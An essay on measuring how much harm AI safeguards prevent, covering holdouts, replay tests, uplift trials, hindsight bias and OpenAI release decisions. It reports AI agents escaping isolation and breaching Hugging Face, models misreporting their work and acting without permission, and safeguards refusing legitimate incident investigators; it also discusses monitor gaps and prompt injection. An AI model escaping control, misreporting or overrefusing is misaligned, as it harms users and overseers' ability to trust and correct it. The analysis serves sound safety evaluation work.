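Near misses and other early signs can show whether a risk is rising or falling, but not how much harm a safeguard has prevented. That amount is H(0) − H(1), the harm without the safeguard minus the harm with it. A team has to estimate H(0) from something it can observe. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the strongest.

| Method | Where the estimate of H(0) comes from | What has to be true |
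|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | Users chosen at random to go without the safeguard | Protecting one group doesn't affect the other, and the team counts harm equally well in both |
| Staggered introduction | Places that get the safeguard later | Without the safeguard, harm would have changed by the same proportion everywhere |
| Comparison with similar places or firms | Those that did less to prevent the harm | They faced the same danger and differed only in how much they did |
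| Replay test | Records of a past incident | Someone would have acted on the alert in time |
| Calculation from blocked attempts | The attempts that the safeguard stopped | Every rate in the calculation is roughly right |

### Leaving some users unprotected

In a randomised holdout, chance decides who goes without the safeguard, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) reported such an experiment on Twitter in *Reconsidering Tweets*. When software flagged a draft tweet as offensive, the user saw a prompt suggesting that they reconsider. A control group never saw the prompt. The prompted group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group.

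People cancelled about 9% of the prompted tweets and revised about 22%. Counting all of these as successes would suggest a much larger effect, but many of the revised tweets were still offensive. The prompts may also have reduced offensive tweets in the control group, because prompted tweets attracted fewer offensive replies and some of the people who would have written those replies may have been in that group. If so, the 6% estimate is slightly too low.

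People in a holdout suffer harm that the developer could have prevented. Suppose the only safeguard on the invented email assistant is a filter that blocks 4,200 of the 5,000 hostile instructions each month. The assistant obeys 20% of the other 800, which leads to 160 harmful actions. A holdout group with 1% of the traffic would have an average of 10 harmful actions a month without the filter, compared with 1.6 with it, a difference of about 8.4.

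Multiplying 8.4 by 100 gives an estimate of 840 harmful actions prevented a month across all users. But counts this small vary a lot by chance. If the team saw 10 harmful actions in the holdout in one month, the 95% confidence interval for the number prevented a month would run from about 320 to 1,680. After a year at the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 670 to 1,040, but by then the holdout would have caused about 100 extra harmful actions.

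A holdout can be defensible if the team doesn't yet know whether the filter works, the losses are small, and the developer refunds them in full. The team should also set an end date and a number of losses at which it will stop early. Once it has good evidence that the filter works, it has little reason to leave anyone unprotected. A holdout would be indefensible for conversations about suicide, or for any danger that would be intolerable even once.

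Several alternatives do less harm. The team could run blocked emails through a copy of the assistant connected to a simulated payment system, and count how many the copy obeys. No money would move, but the team wouldn't learn how many users would have noticed the payment and recovered it. The team could also give half its users the current filter and half a new one. Everyone would still have a filter, and the team would learn which is better, but not how much harm either prevents compared with no filter.

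### Introducing a safeguard in stages

A developer that plans to protect everyone can still learn a lot by doing it in stages. Suppose it releases the assistant's filter in Canada in March and in Britain in May. The harmful actions in the table are invented.

| | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (filter from March) | 500 | 120 |
| Britain (no filter yet) | 400 | 440 |

A simple before-and-after comparison in Canada suggests that the filter prevented 380 harmful actions in April. But attacks rose by 10% in Britain over the same period. If they would also have risen by 10% in Canada without the filter, Canada would have had 550 harmful actions instead of 120, so the filter prevented 430.

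The estimate would be wrong if the filter had driven criminals from Canada to Britain. Canada might then have stayed at 500 without the filter, so the filter would have prevented 380 harmful actions there but caused 40 in Britain, a net benefit of 340. The team could look for signs of this, such as the same criminals appearing in both countries. Where it can, it should also randomize the order in which countries get the filter, because if it starts with the worst-affected country, harm may fall there anyway as an unusual wave of attacks ends.

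Economists have often used staggered changes in the law in this way. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states that began to require seat belts at different times. They found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, but by significantly less than the estimate the federal road safety agency was using.

### The year 2000 problem

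Even when nobody plans a comparison, one can arise because some countries or firms do much less prevention than others. The best-known case in computing is the year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing these programs, which the US Commerce Department estimated cost the United States about $100 billion.

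Very little went badly wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries that had started Y2K repairs late or spent little on them, such as Italy and Russia. The many small firms that had waited to see what would break also had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money spent on repairs had therefore been wasted, because if the repairs had prevented a disaster, those who made few of them should have suffered one.

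Defenders of the work reply that the comparison isn't fair. Many of the countries that did less also depended less on computers, so they had less to lose. They also benefited from repairs that others had paid for. An Italian firm that bought the latest version of an American program, for example, got the date fixes with it. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas, who worked on the problem, has argued that the repairs removed many faults that would have caused serious trouble.

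Some faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received incorrect assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't discover the error until May 2000, so a review of the first week in January would have missed it.

The dispute persists partly because the two sides are estimating different things. The experience of Italy and Russia suggests that an extra year of local checking was often worth little once the main suppliers had corrected their products. We can't infer from it what would have happened if nobody had corrected anything, because no country was in that position. Quiggin's argument is therefore much stronger against the spending on that extra checking than against all of the spending.

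An organisation could have directly tested what its repairs prevented by keeping an unrepaired copy of each system, setting the copy's clock forward to 2000 and recording what failed. Engineers did set clocks forward to find faults. If they had also recorded how much disruption each fault would have caused, and whether staff could have worked around it, there would be much less disagreement now.

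### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

A replay test checks whether a new safeguard would have caught an old incident. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, in which automated checks examine what models do and pass the most worrying cases to people. In October 2026 it ran the records of the incident through the new system. According to Diario TI, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out of their isolated environment. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to the Tribune, OpenAI believes its staff would have had "time to interrupt the activity" well before the models reached outside services.

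A replay is useful for finding out whether a safeguard would still miss something that has already happened. A failure would have been very bad news for the new system. But there are several reasons why a success is weaker evidence than it looks:

- **The designers knew the answer.** OpenAI built the expanded system after studying this incident. The next incident may look different.
- **The safeguard has to see the activity.** A replay gives it the records, but a live system may miss some. In their pilot review of the earlier system, METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the internal coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.
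- **An alert doesn't stop anything by itself.** When a real alert reached staff on 27 June, they let the evaluation continue.
- **The agents might have tried something else.** Agents that had found a way out twice might have found a third after staff closed the second.

The time an alert arrives could also matter. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, only alerts from OpenAI's most advanced training can wake someone at any hour, while most others wait for office hours. The breach took place between a Saturday and a Monday, during an evaluation. An alert that arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday would go unread for 63 hours if it waited until 9 a.m. on Monday, about twice as long as the warning in the replay. The automatic pause that OpenAI is building for unanswered critical alerts would largely solve this problem.

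Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay, and the company hasn't published how often its monitors detect a problem or raise a false alarm. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* had similarly claimed in August that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Those safeguards weren't running in the evaluation, so the claim is better evidence of where OpenAI had placed them than of how well they worked.

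In September 2026, monitoring detected that a model in training had got around its network isolation. This is better evidence because it was a live event that the designers hadn't seen in advance. A person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This shows that monitors can detect a model's action and alert a person who then reviews it. But it is one success, and nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many similar events the monitors missed. The harm prevented is also unknown, since the model might have done nothing more with its access.

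A developer could make replays much more informative by keeping some incidents secret from the people who design the monitors. The replays should also include ordinary activity, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every incident. The developer could also send the alerts to staff without telling them which are tests. If 18 of 20 secret incidents triggered an alert and staff stopped 12 of them in time, the developer could claim a success rate of 60%, not 90%.

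### Why 6,000 blocked attacks are not 6,000 harms prevented

Developers often have no comparison group and no suitable incident to replay, but they nearly always know how many times a safeguard acted. Suppose the assistant's filter blocks 6,000 emails a month. The team might be tempted to announce that it had stopped 6,000 attacks. To estimate how many losses it prevented, the team has to multiply by four more figures, all of them invented here:

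- 70% of the blocked emails were truly hostile. The rest were harmless.
- The assistant would have obeyed 20% of the hostile ones.
- 50% of those successes would have caused a loss. In the others, the bank would have returned the money or the user would have cancelled in time.
- 70% of those losses would not simply have happened elsewhere. In the other 30%, the criminal moved on and stole the money from someone else.

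The result is

6,000 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 294 losses prevented a month.

That is about 5% of the number of blocks. The first two steps give 840 harmful actions. The team could check this figure with a holdout, which would estimate the same quantity, but would need other evidence for the last two steps.

The team wouldn't know any of these rates exactly, so the next table gives a plausible range for each and shows how much the answer changes when only that rate varies.

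| Rate | Range | Losses prevented a month |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked emails that were truly hostile | 60–80% | 252–336 |
| Hostile emails the assistant would have obeyed | 10–30% | 147–441 |
| Successes that would have caused a loss | 30–70% | 176–412 |
| Losses that would not have happened elsewhere | 50–90% | 210–378 |
| All four at once | As above | 54–907 |

The estimate reaches its extremes of 54 and 907 only if all four guesses are wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely unless the errors share a cause. The team should still publish the range, because 294 alone would look far more certain than it is.

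The table also shows that the most helpful next step would be to measure how often the assistant would have obeyed, which the team can do with a copy of the assistant. If the copy obeyed 200 of 1,000 blocked hostile emails, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be 17.5% to 22.5%, and the full range would narrow to between 95 and 680 losses.

The number of blocks can also change for reasons unrelated to prevention. If engineers made the filter stricter and it blocked another 3,000 harmless emails, the total would rise by half, but the number of losses prevented would stay the same. One criminal whose software retried an email 500 times would add 500 blocks. And if the filter became so good that criminals gave up, the count would fall towards zero even though the filter was preventing the most harm.

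The same caution applies to other counts of what a safety team does. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. That number is worth knowing, especially after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have hurt someone, or how many the police stopped. OpenAI plans to publish its first regular report on this work in early 2027. The report would be much more useful if it included what happened after the referrals.

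### Uplift trials and how much there is to prevent

For rare and catastrophic harms, a developer may have no successful attacks to count. It can still estimate uplift, which is how much more someone who wanted to cause harm could do with its model than with the other means available. Uplift limits what a safeguard can prevent. If 10% of novices could complete a dangerous task with a search engine and 14% could do it with a model, then refusing every such request would prevent only the extra 4 percentage points.

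Measuring uplift therefore requires a group of people who don't use the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that reports on red teaming rarely include one. They recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools, the AI system working by itself, and people working with the AI system. They measure uplift as a ratio,

U = performance with AI / performance without it,

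so a value of 1 means that the model makes no difference. If nobody can do the task without AI and some people can do it with AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that needs the closest scrutiny.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little biology experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks modeled the work of producing a virus.

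Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but that could also have been chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

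The percentages for the core sequence come from only 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. A rough calculation from those counts gives an uplift ratio of 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore good evidence against the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to matter, but it can't rule out a doubling.

On this evidence, refusing to help novices with laboratory work in mid-2025 would have prevented little harm. That isn't much reassurance about later models, because both models and people's skill at using them had improved by November 2026. The trial also didn't test people with laboratory training, who might gain more because they could act on better advice.

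Researchers can't ethically ask people to make a real weapon, so every such trial uses a substitute task, and success on the substitute may not predict success on the real task. Large trials also take months. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict the uplift of new models from their scores on standard tests, and running new trials when the prediction crosses a limit set in advance. This is sensible, but the prediction is least reliable when a developer needs it most, for a model much more capable than any in the earlier trials.

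### Better answers as a substitute for less harm

A developer may not be able to observe a harm that happens in someone's private life, but it can observe how its model responded. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Cyberbullying Research Center calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages represent more than 1.2 million and about 560,000 people, respectively.

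These estimates are very sensitive to errors in detection. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 would be at risk. The detector would flag 1,485 of them, along with 9,985 people who weren't at risk, so only 13% of the people it flagged would be at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

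OpenAI had updated GPT-5 on 3 October, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, to respond better in these conversations. The company measured the change in three ways.

| Measure | Compared with | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and related conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in undesired responses in real use | The previous GPT-5 | 65% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Clinicians' ratings of responses in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired | 39% fewer undesired |
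| Share of responses that passed an automated test | The previous GPT-5 | 77% to 91% | 27% to 92% |

All three show an improvement, but they differ on its size, partly because they compare the new model with different predecessors. Clinicians who rated the same response agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so there is no perfect standard to measure against.

The rise from 27% to 92% may overstate the improvement. OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models did not yet respond well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A new model will usually do better on questions chosen because the old one failed them, even if it is no better overall. OpenAI also says that the error rates don't represent average use.

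Later figures have the same strengths and weaknesses. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether they rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In October, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If so, failures fell from 14% to about 1%.

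OpenAI also published a new set of 1,215 artificial conversations in September, with marking criteria written by clinicians. Other developers can use it, which will make comparisons easier. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out, the company designed the test, chose one of its own models to do the marking and published the results. The test's mix of topics doesn't match how often they come up in ChatGPT.

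Outsiders have found improvement too. Digital Trends mentions a study by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. But CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media found ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers' accounts held conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A good reply in the chat wouldn't make up for a missing alert if the teenager needed help that day.

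Even a perfectly measured 65% reduction in bad responses doesn't mean 65% less harm, because some people would have been safe after a bad response and others would have come to harm even after a good one. To estimate the harm prevented, OpenAI would need to know how much more often people come to harm after a bad response than they would have after a good one. It could follow up with users who agree to take part, and release future improvements in some countries before others when it can't release them everywhere at once. Until then, the figures are weak evidence of how many people have been helped, though they are good evidence that the model behaves better.

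### Subtracting the costs

A safeguard can prevent a lot of harm and still not be worth using. The assistant's filter blocks legitimate emails, uses computing power on every task, and needs staff to handle complaints. Suppose preventing a loss saves $3,000, each false alarm costs a user $40 in late fees and wasted time, and the filter costs a fifth of a cent to run on each of the 50 million tasks. The table uses the estimates of 54, 294 and 907 losses prevented.

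| Monthly benefit or cost | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $162,000 | $882,000 | $2,721,000 |
| False alarms | −$96,000 | −$72,000 | −$48,000 |
| Computing | −$100,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Staff | −$60,000 | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Net benefit | −$94,000 | $650,000 | $2,513,000 |

The filter is probably worth keeping, but at the low end of the estimates it does more harm than good. If its costs match the central estimate, it would have to prevent about 78 losses a month to break even.

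The harm done by refusing harmless requests is harder to see, because people who are refused often go elsewhere. The Hugging Face incident is an unusually clear example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's security staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out, so they blocked the requests. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

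Developers sometimes choose to refuse harmless questions. CNA reports that OpenAI will limit practical information about weapons for teenagers even when their questions show no sign of violent intent. This may be reasonable, but the company should still count the harmless questions it refuses. OpenAI does report unnecessary refusals alongside unsafe answers for GPT-6 Astra, and says the model improved on both. Reporting both is good practice because a model could score well on unsafe answers by refusing every question, or on unnecessary refusals by refusing none.

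Delay also has drawbacks. During OpenAI's 11-day pause in training, expensive computers may have stood idle or done less valuable work, and anything useful the models could have done was postponed. These losses might be small compared with the harm from another breach, but nobody can compare them properly without estimating how likely another breach was.

A team can often cut the costs without giving up the safeguard. The assistant could hold a suspicious payment and ask the user about it instead of blocking the email. If that reduced the cost of a false alarm from $40 to $1, and users rejected hostile payments as reliably as the filter had stopped them, the net cost under the low estimate would fall from $94,000 a month to $400.

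## Judging a safety team after an incident and after a quiet year

Suppose the invented email assistant goes a year without a serious incident, and its developer has to decide whether the safety team did good work. Even good work leaves some risk. Say it leaves an average of 0.1 serious incidents a year, while poor work leaves 0.5. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−rate), which is 90.5% for good work and 60.7% for poor work. A manager who began by thinking the two equally likely should now believe that the work was good with probability

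0.905 / (0.905 + 0.607) = 60%.

Over five years, the chances of no incident are 60.7% for good work and 8.2% for poor work, so the same manager's belief rises to

0.607 / (0.607 + 0.082) = 88%.

The answer depends heavily on how often incidents would happen if the work were poor:

| Serious incidents a year, good work | Serious incidents a year, poor work | Belief that the work is good after one quiet year | After five quiet years |
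|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 51% | 55% |

If a hazard is common, a quiet year is good evidence that the safety team's work on it wasn't dreadful, but it does little to distinguish good work from mediocre work. It shows almost nothing about how well the team prevents rare catastrophes. Waiting five years for more evidence isn't practical, because most of the staff, the model and the attacks will have changed by then.

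An incident is stronger evidence than a quiet year, but it doesn't prove that a safety team's work is poor. If a good team averages 0.1 serious incidents a year and a poor team 0.5, a year with exactly one incident lowers the probability that the work is good from 50% to 23%. A good team still has a 39% chance of at least one serious incident in five years. A company that replaced its safety team after every serious incident would lose many good teams, and one that paid a bonus for every quiet year would pay it to a poor team in about three years out of five. Yearly reviewers should count incidents but spend most of their time examining the work itself.

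### What people get wrong once they know the outcome

Reviewing a safety team's work after an incident is hard because knowing the outcome makes it seem to have been more likely. Baruch Fischhoff showed this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account, while he told each of four other groups a different ending. People who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, and those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and they still rated it as too likely. Knowing the ending also changed which facts people considered relevant.

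Hindsight bias distorts estimates of how likely something was, while outcome bias distorts judgements of whether a decision was good, even when everyone agrees on the odds. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) reports five studies with students that demonstrated outcome bias. In one case, a surgeon operated on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students knew everything the surgeon knew, but they rated the decision as better when the man lived than when he died, although those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count.

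In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested how much hindsight affects judgments of negligence. A city had to decide whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter, in case ice or debris jammed against it and flooded nearby property. One group judged the precaution in advance, as if at a planning hearing, and 24% thought the city should take it. Another group had nearly the same evidence but learned that a flood had happened, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A third group learned of the flood and was also warned about hindsight, but the warning made no significant difference.

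That last result matters most for a company designing a review, because keeping the outcome from the reviewers would be better than the obvious remedy of reminding them to be fair.

The calculation above uses outcomes, and a bad outcome is a reason to suspect that a team overlooked something. But once reviewers have a complete record of what the team knew when it decided, the outcome adds nothing to their judgement of that decision.

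### A procedure for reviewing a miss

Suppose the following June, criminals hide instructions in calendar invitations, and the assistant sends them 400 payments before staff stop it. The developer wants to know whether the team should have prevented this.

A review after an incident should first establish what people knew and when. Reviewers should collect the dated documents, test results and messages before interviewing anyone, because people's memories change once they know the outcome. The timeline should show who knew each fact. In the Hugging Face incident, for instance, two teams at OpenAI had seen signs that the leaders responsible in July didn't know about.

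Next, reviewers judge the decision without knowing the outcome. They receive the file as it stood on the day of the launch, mixed with files on several other launches, some of which went well. For each launch, they estimate how likely serious harm was, say whether they would have launched, and list what else they would have asked for. If five of six reviewers would have launched the assistant, the decision was probably reasonable.

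The person who assembles the file can give the outcome away by including every memo about invitations and leaving out the 200 memos about other things. Including everything the decision-makers received that month is safer. If the incident is so well known that nobody can judge it blind, the developer can disguise the product, or at least use reviewers from another industry. It can also tell only half the reviewers the outcome and compare how often each half finds fault, which shows roughly how much of the criticism comes from hindsight.

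The reviewers then ask what a competent team elsewhere did. If three other developers had tested calendar invitations by that date, the team can hardly claim that nobody could have thought of it. Even if none had, that isn't a complete defence. Learned Hand, the judge behind the negligence formula, dealt with this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radio receivers missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few other tugs had receivers either, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and obvious precaution. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, especially those that measure their own care against their competitors'.

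Finally, the reviewers sort the miss into one of four groups.

| Finding | How it would look in this case | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not foreseeable | Nobody had reported such an attack, and the blind reviewers didn't think of it | Add the hazard to the list and blame nobody |
| Foreseeable but not listed | Researchers had published similar attacks on other assistants, but the team hadn't looked for them | Improve the search for hazards |
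| Listed but not tested | The hazard had an owner and a date, but nobody ran an adequate test | Find out who let the date pass and why the launch went ahead |
| Known and accepted | The head of payments put the chance at 5% a year and accepted it in writing | Check whether the estimate and the reasons were sound when she made them |

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update belongs in the third group, since staff had discussed the risk but had no launch test for it.

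People are most likely to judge the fourth group unfairly. A team that accepts 20 risks, each with a 5% chance of happening in a year, should expect an average of one to happen each year. If none ever does, the team's estimates are probably too high, and it may be spending too much on precautions. Reviewers should therefore look at all 20 decisions, including the one that went wrong.

### Scoring what the team predicted

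A developer can also measure how well its team anticipates harm by having the team write down probabilities before a launch and scoring them afterwards. Each forecast needs a deadline and an event that anyone can check, such as "at least 20 users lose money to instructions hidden in calendar invitations by 31 December". One way to score the forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

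Suppose the team lists ten hazards and one of them occurs. A forecaster who gave each a 10% chance would score

(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09.

One who gave 60% to the hazard that occurred and 3% to each of the rest would score

(0.4² + 9 × 0.03²) / 10 = 0.017.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% on the right hazard, 3% on each of the others | 0.017 |
| 10% on every hazard | 0.090 |
| 0% on every hazard | 0.100 |
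| 60% on a wrong hazard, 3% on each of the others | 0.131 |

A forecaster who exaggerates a risk or plays it down gets a worse expected score than one who reports it honestly. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

But the third row shows a weakness, which is that someone who denied every risk would do only slightly worse than someone who took all ten seriously. A developer worried about complacency can use the logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened), which is infinite for a forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened.

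Forecasts also affect what happens. If the team gives a hazard a 60% chance, engineers may fix it, and the forecast will then look wrong even though the warning was useful. The team should therefore make its forecasts after it has chosen the safeguards, and make new forecasts if the safeguards change. It should also forecast the chance of a serious harm that isn't on the list, because otherwise it could score very well while missing the worst event of the year.

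Ten hazards in one year are far too few to judge a team's calibration, meaning whether events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Even with 50 independent forecasts of 10%, a perfectly calibrated team would have about a 94% chance of seeing anywhere from two to nine of the events occur.

Scoring forecasts doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance each year and another gives it 1%. In a year without one, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.0001, and it would take about 330 such years to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. If the catastrophe does happen, both will look wrong. The team can still forecast events that would have to come earlier, such as whether a red team will get a model out of its sandbox by June. Being good at these forecasts is some evidence of judgement, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster is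 right about the catastrophe.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

If a developer cancels a release, nobody will find out what the release would have done. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company pulled the GPT-6.1 Astra launch in a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes. The model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at finishing difficult tasks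 where earlier models gave up.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) quotes Jain on the need to find "the right line" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. The email assistant involves the same trade-off, because users would abandon a version that asked about every payment but would lose money if it never asked.

Jain said that OpenAI holds released models to a particularly high bar (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). But the press accounts include no test scores and no description of where the bar was.

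Supporters took the decision as a sign that OpenAI was serious about safety. thezvi praised the company for cancelling the release and being open about it, and argued that customers could do without a version less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the announcement came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Accepting such drawbacks makes a company's stated concern for safety more believable.

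Jackson expected others to call the announcement publicity, meant to make the model sound powerful. He thought this unlikely, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A more ordinary explanation is that the model wasn't a good product. Sam Altman partly encouraged this reading when he told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business and that the model wouldn't have been good for users. The model could have been both unsafe and a poor product, because an agent that misreports its work is dangerous and annoying. But if OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for the decision, it is weak evidence of what the company would do when those reasons conflict.

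Jackson's main objection was that a private company shouldn't make this decision at all. Even if OpenAI chose well, its competitors have strong incentives to release models that OpenAI would hold back. He also pointed out that GPT-6 Astra was still on the market, although the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

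The next release makes the bar harder to identify. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The way GPT-6.1 reported on its work was one of OpenAI's two reasons for holding it back. The new fault may be much milder, but outsiders can't tell unless OpenAI publishes comparable results for the cancelled model.

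OpenAI could do so fairly easily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of deception and of obeying restrictions, and a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated use of Codex. If OpenAI published the same tests for all three models, along with the limits it had set beforehand, readers could see whether it had applied one standard to both decisions. The simulation could also give a rough estimate of what the cancellation prevented. Suppose it predicted 30 unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks for GPT-6.1 and 10 for GPT-6. With 10 million tasks a month, the cancellation would have prevented about 2,000 unauthorised actions a month. These figures are invented, and most such actions might have done no harm, but a real estimate would let people debate the effects of the decision instead of OpenAI's motives.

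An outsider would also need to know who could have overruled Jain and whether anyone tried. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Publishing the findings would also help outsiders judge the decision, since a known fault in training would be a better reason to cancel than a vague dislike of the results.

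On the public evidence, the decision looks sensible. OpenAI gave specific reasons and accepted a delay of about seven weeks, a small sacrifice if those reasons were true. Later events can't do much to confirm this, because GPT-6.1 might have caused trouble even if GPT-6.2 causes none.

### Why prevention goes unrewarded

Companies often praise decisions like this one and still cut the work that makes them possible. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how this happens without anyone being foolish or lazy. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals and telecommunications. In their model, output depends on how long people work and on how capable the process is, which in turn depends on maintenance, training and improvement. The damage builds up in stages:

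1. A team misses a target, and its manager presses everyone to work harder.
2. People give up breaks and work longer. When they run out of hours, they skip maintenance and improvement.
3. Output rises at once, because neglected equipment takes time to wear out.
4. The manager sees the rise and concludes that pressure works.
5. Months later the process deteriorates, output falls, and the manager applies more pressure.

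To illustrate the fourth stage, suppose a team needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. People find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and four by dropping improvement work. The manager sees only the six extra hours, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. By the time the damage appears, its cause is too far in the past to be obvious, and the manager can easily assume that the staff have started slacking again.

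Staff make this worse by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed defects, hoping someone else would have to admit to one first. Meanwhile, the company promotes the people who rescue troubled projects, and when they become senior managers, they tend to favour others like themselves.

Escaping this costs money before it saves any. When BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began doing more planned maintenance in 1994, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. At the chemical company Du Pont, plants that adopted a similar programme cut maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. The plants weren't assigned at random, so better-run plants may have been quicker to adopt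 the programme, but the difference is still large enough to take seriously.

An AI safety team could fall into the same trap. The assistant's team might skip three months of work on new attack tests to meet a launch date. The assistant would still pass the old tests, so the managers would see an earlier launch and no loss of safety. This neglect can also stay hidden longer than neglect at a refinery. Neglected pumps eventually break, and the managers find out, but a neglected rare hazard may cause no harm for ten years, and everyone involved may be promoted in the meantime.

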